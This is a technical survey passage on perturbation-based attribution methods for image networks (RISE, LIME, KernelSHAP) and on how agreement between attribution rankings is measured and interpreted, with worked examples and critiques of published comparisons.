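RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk and colleagues generate each mask as follows:

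1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which turns the hard steps between cells into gradual transitions.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position, so that the cell borders differ from mask to mask.

RISE multiplies the image by the mask, runs the network on the result and records the class probability. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

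S(λ) = (1 / (N × E[M])) Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ),

where I is the image, M_i is the i-th mask, f(I ⊙ M_i) is the output for the masked image and E[M] is the average mask value. The fill value is zero, which means black or the average colour depending on whether the network expects images with the average subtracted.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets a pixel's RISE score more simply, as the average output over all masks that keep the pixel, ignoring the masks' gradual transitions. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero. Suppose RISE keeps or blackens each pixel of the toy network separately, with probability one half. The network's score is 6 whenever pixel 2 stays, 3 when pixel 1 stays without pixel 2, and 0 when both are missing. The average outputs are (4.5, 6, 3.75, 3.75). Pixels 3 and 4 are irrelevant, and their score of 3.75 is the average over all masks. Subtracting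 the average output over the masks that hide each pixel gives (1.5, 4.5, 0, 0). This subtraction never changes the order when every pixel has the same chance of staying visible. Unlike single-pixel occlusion, RISE gives pixel 1 some credit, because some masks hide pixel 2 and the edge at pixel 1 then determines the score.

In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph that contained only sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

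Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for using a coarse grid. Changing pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which slight changes to pixel values cause large changes in the output. It would also allow 2^50,176 possible masks, compared with 2^49 for the small grid. Because 2^49 is still about 560 trillion, RISE uses only a sample of the masks. They used 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, chosen by experiment.

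Sampling the masks leaves some noise in the ranking. If the class probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across masks, the average over the 4,000 or so masks that keep a given pixel has a standard error of about 0.005. Pixels in different parts of the image whose true scores differ by less than this can easily swap ranks between runs, and halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with background noise and report that it occurs especially when the objects in an image differ in size.

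### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also tests random combinations, but it uses regions drawn from the image itself and fits a surrogate model to the outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier by approximating it near one input with a model that people can understand. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default procedure for images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021).

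1. **Segmentation.** LIME divides the image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It links each point to a nearby point where the points lie closer together, then cuts the links that are too long. Pixels that remain linked form a superpixel. A typical image has about 100 of them.
2. **Sampling.** For each of 1,000 copies of the image, LIME switches every superpixel on or off with probability one half. A vector z of ones and zeros records the result.
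3. **Replacement.** Each superpixel that is off takes on its own mean colour. The user can choose a fixed colour instead.
4. **Prediction.** The network processes every copy, which gives 1,000 outputs y.
5. **Weighting.** Copies closer to the original get more weight. LIME measures closeness by the cosine distance between z and a vector of ones. If a copy keeps k of the d superpixels, this distance is D = 1 − √(k/d), and the weight is π = exp(−D² / (2 × 0.25²)). The number 0.25 is the kernel width.
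6. **Regression.** LIME fits a linear model β₀ + Σ_j β_j z_j to the outputs by weighted ridge regression. It chooses the coefficients that minimise Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ‖β‖², where i runs over the copies. The last term, with λ = 1, discourages large coefficients.
7. **Map.** Every pixel receives the coefficient of its superpixel.

LIME's usual display highlights only the superpixels with the highest positive coefficients, most often five. A full pixel ranking must use all the coefficients, and it contains large ties because all pixels in a superpixel share one coefficient. Garreau and Mardaoui show a photograph that quickshift divided into 72 superpixels. If the photograph were 224 by 224 pixels, each superpixel would contain about 700 tied pixels on average.

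For the toy network, we treat each pixel as its own superpixel, replace removed pixels with black and weight all copies equally. The default replacement would change nothing here, because the mean colour of a single pixel is its own colour. Without the ridge penalty, the best linear model is 0.75 + 1.5z₁ + 4.5z₂, so the scores are (1.5, 4.5, 0, 0). The model predicts 6.75 for the original image, where the network gives 6, and 0.75 for a black image, where the network gives 0. These errors remain because a linear model can't express that pixel 1 matters only when pixel 2 is missing.

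The weights do little to make LIME local, because most copies receive similar weights. A copy that keeps half of its superpixels has a weight of 0.50. With 72 superpixels, about 70% of all copies keep between 32 and 40 of them, and their weights range only from 0.41 to 0.60. A sample of 1,000 copies is unlikely to include even one that keeps three quarters of the image. LIME's neighbourhood therefore consists mostly of images with about half of their superpixels replaced, whereas a gradient describes the effect of changes too small to see. The ridge penalty also has little effect. With 1,000 copies, it shrinks all coefficients by roughly 1%, and Garreau and Mardaoui ignore it in their analysis.

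Other LIME implementations use different defaults, so naming the method is not enough for someone else to reproduce a ranking. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original code, uses 5,000 copies and a kernel width of 25. With cosine distance, which never exceeds 1 between such vectors, that width would put every weight above 0.999, and the weighting would have practically no effect. The LIME implementation by DEEL, a research project on explainable machine learning, uses 150 copies, Euclidean distances, a width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2. For an image with 72 superpixels, 150 copies give only about two per coefficient. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* lists 50 superpixels, 1,000 copies and a grey background for images.

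### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with weights that make its coefficients Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. In an image, the players are superpixels or other units, and the winnings are the network's output. Imagine adding the units to an empty image one after another, in random order. The Shapley value of a unit is the average change in output at the moment of adding it, taken over all possible orders. As a formula,

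φ_j = Σ_S (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where d is the number of units, S runs over all sets of units without unit j, |S| is the number of units in S, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are present.

In the toy network with a black fill, only the order of pixels 1 and 2 matters. If pixel 1 comes first, each of the two adds 3. If pixel 2 comes first, it adds 6 and pixel 1 adds nothing. Averaged over all orders, the four pixels' contributions are (1.5, 4.5, 0, 0). They sum to 6 because the contributions in every order add up to the difference in output between the full image and the empty one.

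These are also the coefficients of the equally weighted regression, but only because no more than two pixels interact. Suppose that three superpixels together add 1 to the output, but only when all three are visible, and that a fourth adds 0.3 by itself. If the superpixels are revealed in random order, each of the three has a one in three chance of being the last of the three, so each has a Shapley value of 0.33 and ranks above the fourth. In a regression with equal weights, each of the three gets only 0.25, because the other two are both visible in a quarter of the copies, so the fourth ranks first. LIME would also rank the fourth first in an image with many superpixels, because its default weights are then nearly equal.

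KernelSHAP replaces LIME's weights with the Shapley kernel,

w(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)),

where C(d, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size. The formula divides by zero when S is empty or contains every unit. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that these infinite weights act as constraints, which force the surrogate model to match the network exactly on the empty image and on the original. In software a large number can stand in for infinity, and *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions one million. The constraints give KernelSHAP the completeness that LIME lacks.

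With 72 superpixels there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible copies, so KernelSHAP also has to sample them. It can draw copies with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and then weight them all equally, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) calls the "KernelSHAP trick". About a fifth of the sampled copies then keep or remove exactly one superpixel. LIME practically never generates such copies, so the two methods fit similar models to very different sets of copies.

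*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes a simpler way to estimate Shapley values, which is to repeatedly shuffle the units, find those that come before unit j, and average the change in output from adding j to them. KernelSHAP uses every run of the network to estimate all the values at once, which makes better use of the computation. It is less clear how many runs KernelSHAP needs. *The Explanation Game* reports good estimates from a small fraction of all possible copies, but for 72 superpixels even a billionth of them would be almost 5 trillion. *FastSHAP* (2021) notes that KernelSHAP often needs many samples for an accurate estimate.

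The Shapley formula doesn't define the output when a unit is absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish filling absent units from one fixed reference, averaging over fillings from many references, and averaging over contents that are likely given the visible units. If only the muzzle of a greyhound is visible, random fillings from other photographs will seldom supply a matching ear. Likely contents usually will, so averaging over them attributes some of the ear's effect on the output to the muzzle. The two averages are the same only when the units are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not, so two correct computations of Shapley values can rank the same superpixels differently.

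### Computing time

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed ten of the methods described so far, along with three others, in *Does Explainability Transfer?* They report milliseconds per explanation for 224 by 224 images, averaged over 1,000 images and eight networks on one Nvidia graphics card. Only one network, ResNet-50, is a conventional convolutional network. The other seven are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across the patches, or hybrids of the two designs.

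| Method | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 |
| Gradient times input | 22.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 |
| Vanilla gradient | 31.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 32.7 |
| VarGrad | 40.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 479.6 |
| RISE | 669.9 |
| LIME | 1,488.1 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 |

Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, more than 500 times as long as SmoothGrad. But Nishankar and colleagues do not give the patch size and stride for occlusion, the number of masks for RISE or the number of samples for LIME and SmoothGrad. These settings determine how many times the network runs, and running time is roughly proportional to that number, so the times in the table depend on the settings as much as on the methods. If RISE used 4,000 masks, each run took only 0.17 milliseconds, which is very fast for the larger networks in the group, so it probably used fewer masks.

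The differences in running time among the fastest methods mean little. SmoothGrad repeats the vanilla gradient on noisy copies of the image, so it can't require less computation, yet it took a third less time. Overhead such as loading and start-up probably accounts for much of these short times. The large gap between the fast gradient methods and occlusion is more credible, because Muzellec and colleagues also measured a large gap on ResNet50.

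### What coarse units and many runs gain and lose

Perturbation methods take more time, but they measure the effect of large changes directly and can detect features that gradients miss because of saturation. Suppose a network needs only one ear to recognise a dog and the photograph shows two. Slightly changing either ear has no effect on the output, so both derivatives are zero. Covering one ear has no effect either, so occlusion with a small patch also misses them. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP test copies of the image in which both ears are missing, so they give credit to each ear. Occlusion can do this only with a patch large enough to hide both.

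Perturbation methods also work on a wider range of networks. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a network that writes captions and obtained separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage" in one caption. They needed only the probability of each word, so the same code can work on networks with very different designs.

Coarse units make the sampling feasible, since 1,000 copies are enough to estimate scores for 72 superpixels but not for 50,176 pixels. They also keep the ranking from depending on the exact values of single pixels, where gradients fluctuate most. But they lose detail, because a superpixel with equally strong evidence for and against a class can get a score near zero, and all its pixels then rank as unimportant. RISE doesn't use units with sharp edges, but its cells are 32 pixels wide, so it can't reliably order neighbouring pixels. Grad-CAM has the same limit on ResNet50.

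More runs reduce the sampling noise, but the ranking still depends on the chosen units and fill. Abhishek and Kamath caution that the results hold for the exact pixels removed and the way they were removed, not for all possible perturbations. The toy network is small enough that occluding its input required no sampling, yet its ranking still changed with the fill colour.

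## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Researchers use many measures of agreement between two rankings because people mean different things by agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 counted a difference in the top features as disagreement, 19 counted a difference in signs, 18 counted a different order among the top features, and 16 counted a different order between particular features, such as salary and credit score. Each kind of disagreement has its own measure, so the same two maps can agree on one measure and disagree on another.

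### Measures that compare the order

Spearman's rho compares each pixel's rank in one map with its rank in the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pixels and d_i is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. Rho is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Because it squares the differences, one pixel that moves 1,000 places lowers rho as much as 100 pixels that move 100 places each.

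Kendall's tau looks at pairs of pixels. A pair is concordant if both maps put the same pixel first, and discordant if they put different pixels first. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pixel pairs. Without ties, the agreement equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, so unrelated rankings have an agreement of 0.5 and a τ of 0. Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and pairwise rank agreement don't take the sizes of the scores into account, and they give the order of the least important pixels as much weight as the order of the most important ones.

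Top-k overlap looks only at the top of the rankings. If T_A and T_B are the sets of the k highest-ranked pixels in each map,

overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / k.

It ignores the order within the top k and everything below it. Sign agreement is stricter, because it counts only the shared pixels that also have the same sign in both maps:

sign agreement = |{i in T_A ∩ T_B : sign(A_i) = sign(B_i)}| / k.

### Measures that compare the scores

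Cosine similarity treats each map as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

cos(A, B) = Σ_i A_i B_i / (√(Σ_i A_i²) × √(Σ_i B_i²)).

The cosine similarity between two maps does not change when all of one map's scores are multiplied by the same positive number. Pearson's r is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each map's average from its scores, so it also does not change when a constant is added to every pixel's score. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks.

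The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from image processing and compares the maps window by window. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for one window as

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average scores in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² their variances and σ_AB their covariance. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the range of possible scores and prevent division by zero. The final value is the average over all windows, so a large empty background counts for more than a small object. SSIM also ignores the ranking as such, since it never asks which of two distant pixels comes first.

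### The same two maps with and without signs

If map A has scores (5, −4, 3, −2, 1) and map B has scores (5, 4, −3, −2, 1), both maps rank the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by absolute value, so rho and tau are both 1.

With signs kept, map A orders the pixels 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 and map B orders them 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. Pixels 2 and 3 trade second and last place between the maps, and the other three keep their places. The squared rank differences add up to 9 + 9 = 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 0.1. Five of the ten pairs are concordant and five are discordant, so tau is 0.

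| Measure | Signs kept | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.10 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.09 | 1 |
| Pearson's r | 0.04 | 1 |
| SSIM (one window, constants set to 0) | 0.03 | 1 |

Sign agreement cannot be computed for the right-hand column, which omits the signs. The top two pixels by absolute value are pixels 1 and 2 in both maps, but only pixel 1 has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.5.

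Readers therefore can't tell which column a study's correlation belongs in unless they know how the study treated signs. Krishna and colleagues choose their top k by magnitude but don't specify whether their rank correlation also uses magnitudes. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) use the same measures in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* and state that they rank by magnitude.

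Keeping or dropping signs affects the rank correlation just as much in real networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the trained weights of Inception V3 with random ones, starting at the last layer, and compared the maps before and after. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero as many layers were randomised. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers were random.

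### Ties and shared zeros

Two maps can also correlate because they give zero to the same pixels. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this point in *A Note about* (2018) about an MNIST version of the randomisation experiment. Nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline gives them all zero, whatever the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly also generated pairs of random positive maps and found a rho above 0.8 when both maps were zero at the same half of the pixels.

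A short calculation gives almost the same figure. If a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining positive scores are unrelated, then

ρ ≈ 3q / (3q + (1 − q)²),

which is 0.86 for q = 0.5 and 0.98 for q = 0.8. This formula gives tied pixels the average of the ranks that they occupy, which is the usual rule. Other rules give other results. If the software breaks ties by position in the image, rho rises to 0.99 for q = 0.8, and if it breaks them at random in each map, rho falls to 0.48. The published formula for pairwise rank agreement has a stranger problem. It only asks whether the first pixel of a pair ranks above the second, so when one map ties the two pixels, the result depends on how someone happened to number them.

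Sundararajan and Taly therefore left out the black pixels. The correlation of absolute values between a trained and a randomised network then dropped from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Little of this remaining correlation comes from the network, because both maps are multiplied by the same pixel values. When they multiplied the same pictures by two sets of random numbers, the average correlation was 0.42, but it was 0 when they kept the signs and included all pixels.

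### Noise, colour channels and resolution

Unlike shared zeros, noise lowers agreement. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM of two maps is closest to zero when their scores are uncorrelated, as in random noise. They extend the point to several other similarity measures. A low value can therefore mean that two methods rely on different pixels or that one of the maps is noisy. If speckle accounts for 80% of the variance in a vanilla gradient map and the other 20% matches a clean map perfectly, Pearson's r is only √0.2, or about 0.45.

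SSIM can also be misleadingly high. For uncorrelated scores, its second factor becomes C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is small only where the scores vary a lot. The usual value of C₂ is (0.03L)², where L is the range of scores, so C₂ is 0.0036 for maps scaled to between −1 and 1. In a window where both maps have a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor is 0.95 even though the scores are uncorrelated. Gradient maps have many such windows because a few extreme pixels determine the scaling.

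Combining the colour channels into one value per pixel can lower agreement between two copies of the same map if each copy uses a different pooling rule. If a pixel's three colour derivatives were independent and normally distributed, the square of their sum and the sum of their squares would have a Pearson correlation of 0.58. The effect is usually smaller because real colour channels resemble each other, but a comparison should use the same pooling rule for both methods.

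Resolution probably affects measured agreement more than any other choice except the sign. Suppose two maps share a coarse pattern with a variance of 1, and each adds its own pixel noise with a variance of 9. Pearson's r is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging both maps over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise variance by 16 and raises r to 0.64. Blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a Grad-CAM cell on ResNet50, raise it to 0.99. The same two maps can therefore agree almost completely about regions while hardly agreeing about single pixels.

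Blurring the maps before comparing them works the same way, and the result depends on whether the blurring comes before or after taking absolute values. The toy network's gradient is (0, 3, −3, 0). Averaging pixels 2 and 3 gives 0, so the most important region disappears, while averaging their absolute values gives 3. Enlarging a coarse map to full size adds no information. LIME gives large groups of pixels the same score, and these ties limit how closely it can match any full pixel ranking.

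### Ranks or scores?

In a typical attribution map, most pixels have scores near zero, and their order is mostly noise. Rank correlations give this order as much weight as the order of the high-scoring pixels. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) cite this as a reason to replace Kendall's tau with Pearson's r. They work on text, where each word has a score, and use the example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One hypothetical method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, and another gives them the same scores in reverse. Both give "great", the word that decides the sentiment, a far higher score (1.00 and 0.80). Pearson's r is 0.99, but tau is −0.43 because the six unimportant words form 15 discordant pairs. Jukić and colleagues add that ranks are also unstable at the top when the highest scores are close together.

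Jukić and colleagues then compared both measures for pairs of attribution methods on two text models and four datasets. Pearson's r was higher wherever agreement was less than perfect, and they took this as a sign that small, meaningless differences had lowered tau. This is weaker evidence than the Rashomon example, because tau is usually lower than r for the same data, even without a tail of unimportant features. For normally distributed scores, τ = (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of 0.44. On one dataset, they measured an r of 0.64 and a tau of 0.43 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that modifies the rules of backpropagation. On another, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP had an r of 0.94 and a tau of 0.68, where the formula predicts 0.78. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so the formula is only a rough guide, but most of the gap between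 the two measures may come from their different scales.

The drawback of following their advice is that Pearson's r depends on the sizes of the scores, which 24 of the 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues thought were not comparable between methods. Squaring every score in a map of positive scores leaves its ranking unchanged but can change r considerably. A few extreme scores can also determine r almost entirely. In the Rashomon example, r would stay close to 1 for any order of the other six words, so it contains practically no information about their ranking.

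These measures can give very different values for the same two maps. For example, two maps of 50,176 pixels might consist of unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, except that the same 500 pixels, 1% of the image, have a score of 10 in both. Pearson's r is then 0.5, Spearman's rho is 0.03 and the top-500 overlap is 1. The overlap is the appropriate measure of whether two methods find the same most important pixels. Rho is low because it measures agreement on the order of all the pixels, and 99% of them are unrelated noise.

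Schwarzschild and colleagues built small examples in which Pearson and Spearman correlations disagree. In one, Pearson's r is almost 1 although the ranks differ widely, as with Rashomon. In the other, r is −0.83 and rho is 1.00. This second disagreement comes from signs, because they computed rho from magnitudes and r from signed values. The two maps in the table above similarly have an r of 0.04 and a rho of 1 if only rho ignores signs.

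### What unrelated maps would score

Two random rankings of n pixels have an expected top-k overlap of k/n. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the top 1,000 features to compare the maps of an image and an adversarially altered copy. With 50,176 pixels, two random rankings would share about 20 of their top 1,000, an overlap of 0.02. If k is half the number of pixels, the expected overlap is 0.5. For sign agreement, the expected value is half as high if the signs are also random.

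The overlap must reach 1 when k equals n, so values for different k are hard to compare. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that agreement on text generally rose with k, and that the effect differed between methods. Their measure divides the average number of words that a method selects by the number of words that at least one method selects. For two methods that share s of their top k words, this is k/(2k − s), which is 0.5 when they share none. A score of 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible for two methods on this measure, but on the measure of Krishna and colleagues it means that half of the top features match.

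Cosine similarity has a high chance level when scores are absolute values, because their products are never negative and so can't cancel. Two maps of unrelated normal noise have a cosine similarity of 2/π, or about 0.64, when absolute values are used, compared with 0 when signs are kept.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* measured chance agreement by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random maps. The average Spearman correlation and SSIM were both below 0.001. But each pixel in the random maps was independent of its neighbours, while attribution maps are often smooth and centred on the object.

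Smooth maps are more likely to have a large correlation by chance. For n independent pixels, the correlation between two unrelated maps has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.0045 for a 224 by 224 image. If each map consists of 49 cells enlarged to full size, the standard deviation is about 0.14, so about one unrelated pair in twenty will have a correlation above 0.28 or below −0.28.

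Centring raises the average rho between unrelated maps. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and occlusion with overlapping patches can favour the middle too. If two maps are zero outside the same central half of the image and have unrelated positive scores inside it, the formula for shared zeros gives a rho of 0.86. A better reference level is the agreement between one method's map of a photograph and the other method's map of a different photograph. These pairs keep the smoothness and the centring but have no object in common. Agreement between two methods on the same photograph is informative to the extent that it exceeds this level.

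### Why images are the sample

Standard software reports a p-value with each correlation, but the p-value assumes that the pixels are independent samples. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, because they lie under the same filters and often belong to the same object. If 50,176 pixels are treated as independent, even a rho of 0.02 is more than four standard errors from zero and looks highly significant. But a LIME map with 72 superpixels has at most 72 separate scores, which makes the standard error about 0.12. Enlarging the image would multiply the number of pixels and shrink the p-value without adding any evidence.

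Separate photographs are much closer to independent samples than pixels within one image, so a sound test computes one correlation per image and tests the average across images. If 50 images give an average of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√50, or about 0.03, and the average is clearly above zero. To test whether method A agrees more with method B than with method C, one computes the difference between the two correlations for each image and tests the average difference. The result applies to other images of the same kind on the same network. Extending it to other networks requires repeating the comparison on several of them.

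## Which methods agree on real image networks?

Few published studies seem to measure how closely attribution methods agree on image networks. Some of the clearest measurements come from Krishna and colleagues, who applied six methods to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Four of the methods were gradient methods (vanilla gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) and two were perturbation methods (LIME and KernelSHAP). LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did not agree at all.

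Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP with each other on a few large image segments, but compared the gradient methods with each other on single pixels. Agreement depends heavily on resolution, so their results don't establish that perturbation methods agree with each other and gradient methods don't. They also didn't compare either perturbation method with any gradient method on images, so their image results can't show that the two families diverge.

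### LIME and KernelSHAP on the same segments

Krishna and colleagues used the PASCAL outlines as superpixels, so LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same segments. Each method used 100 altered copies per photograph, because the scores changed little beyond 50. In the table, rank agreement is the share of the top k segments that have the same place in both rankings, and signed rank agreement counts only those whose scores also have the same sign.

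| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.8977 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.9302 |
| Top-k overlap | 0.9535 |
| Sign agreement | 0.9218 |
| Rank agreement | 0.8478 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.8193 |

These values are high partly because the methods had few segments to rank. The PASCAL outlines mark whole objects, so most photographs have only a handful, whereas LIME's own segmentation produces about 100. If a photograph has just two segments, such as a dog and the background, LIME and KernelSHAP must put them in the same order by signed score, apart from sampling error. In both methods, the weight of an altered copy depends only on how many segments it keeps, so the segment that gives the higher output when kept alone gets the higher coefficient.

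Three segments leave little more room for disagreement. If every photograph had three, and the two methods swapped two segments with adjacent ranks in one photograph out of five and agreed on the rest, the average rho would be 0.90 and the pairwise rank agreement 0.93, almost exactly the measured values. With 100 superpixels, the agreement could be considerably lower, because many more groups of three or more superpixels can then interact, and LIME and KernelSHAP divide the credit for such groups differently. A sample of 100 copies would also provide only one copy per coefficient.

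### Gradient methods pixel by pixel

Krishna and colleagues ranked all the pixels with each gradient method and found a rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, as expected for two unrelated maps. Too few samples probably can't explain this, because the researchers used 400 steps for integrated gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, more than the recommended 300 and 50. They give no numbers in the text for the other gradient pairs, but describe the disagreement as similarly high.

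Two methods can highlight the same object even if their correlation over all pixels is near zero, because the noisy order of the unimportant pixels can hide agreement on the top-ranked ones. How signs were treated is not stated, and it could also affect the correlation a lot, since integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by a difference in pixel value that can reverse the sign of a score.

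Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary with the granularity of the image representation, but they report no direct comparison between LIME and the gradient methods. They could have tested this suggestion by averaging each gradient map over the PASCAL segments, so that all six methods scored the same units and could be compared directly.

### The same methods on tabular data and text

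Krishna and colleagues did compare all six methods with each other on tabular data and text. One tabular dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes. The models predicted whether a defendant's risk score was high or low. On COMPAS, the gradient methods split into two groups. Vanilla gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group. This held for all their measures and for both kinds of model that have gradients, a neural network and a logistic regression.

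People also noticed the split. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers, data scientists and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, choosing for each pair of methods the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Everyone who compared vanilla gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two agreed at least to some extent, while everyone who compared vanilla gradient with integrated gradients thought they disagreed, even in this best case.

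Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the pair with a correlation of 0.001 on images, fall into different groups on tabular data. Their low correlation would therefore be unsurprising even if the gradient methods also formed two close groups on images. But if the other pairs really disagree about as much on images, the pairs that agree closely on tabular data don't agree closely on single pixels.

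The methods disagreed more on a second tabular dataset, German Credit, which has 20 features per loan applicant, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a match is less likely with more features because there are more possible orders. This explanation applies to rank agreement, since two random rankings match on average in one place out of seven on COMPAS and one out of 20 on German Credit. It doesn't apply to Spearman's rho, which averages zero for unrelated rankings of any length.

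The text experiment used an LSTM, a network that reads word by word, to sort 7,600 news items into four topics. Here the four gradient methods did agree more with each other than with the perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Integrated gradients was the least typical of the four, but it still correlated better with the other gradient methods than with either perturbation method. Vanilla gradient and gradient times input, which disagreed strongly on tabular data, shared 61% of their top 11 words. Two random rankings would share about 25%, since 11 words were a quarter of the average text.

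The perturbation methods LIME and KernelSHAP agreed almost perfectly on images, but not on text. There, LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, while KernelSHAP had only 0.2 to 0.4, so LIME agreed more with the gradient methods than KernelSHAP did.

Kamp and colleagues found nearly the reverse grouping in 2023. They used DistilBERT, a small transformer, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME agreed best with Partition SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for groups of words. Every pair with integrated gradients or gradient times input was among those that agreed least. Vanilla gradient was in between, agreeing more with the two perturbation methods than with integrated gradients.

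The studies use different networks and tasks, and they choose the top words differently. Krishna and colleagues choose them by the magnitude of their scores, so a word that strongly opposes the predicted class counts as important. Kamp and colleagues choose the words with the highest scores, which leaves such words out. This difference alone could change which methods seem to agree.

Kamp and colleagues also showed that their grouping depends on the number of words compared. Instead of a fixed number, they selected every word that scored above the sentence average and above both of its neighbours. This gave an average of 7.3 words per instance for integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. Integrated gradients and gradient times input then agreed better with the other methods, and the perturbation methods lost their advantage. Because the grouping changes this easily on text, it is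 a poor basis for predicting which methods agree on images.

### Gradient methods against occlusion, RISE and LIME

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) has the most direct comparison of gradient and perturbation methods on an image network. It reports Spearman correlations between pairs of methods on VGG19, using test images that combine photographs of different classes in a grid. When all methods were applied at the input layer, the gradient and perturbation methods correlated moderately to strongly, both within each family and across the two. Grad-CAM and its relatives were the exception, correlating poorly with the other methods and even with each other.

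This contradicts a simple division into gradient and perturbation methods, with two reservations. First, the correlations are direct evidence about pixel rankings only if they compare the maps themselves. If they compare how well each method locates the right photograph in the grid, they show that the methods succeed on the same images, which is weaker agreement. Second, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), an earlier study with a similar design, used only occlusion and RISE as its perturbation methods. If the later study used the same two, its result can't be extended to LIME.

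Grad-CAM did poorly mostly because it was applied at the input layer instead of the last feature maps, where it is normally used. When all methods were applied to the last layer of VGG19, their correlations with each other were moderate to strong. Grad-CAM at the last layer also correlated much better with the other methods at the input than Grad-CAM at the input did. Integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated better after blurring with a large kernel.

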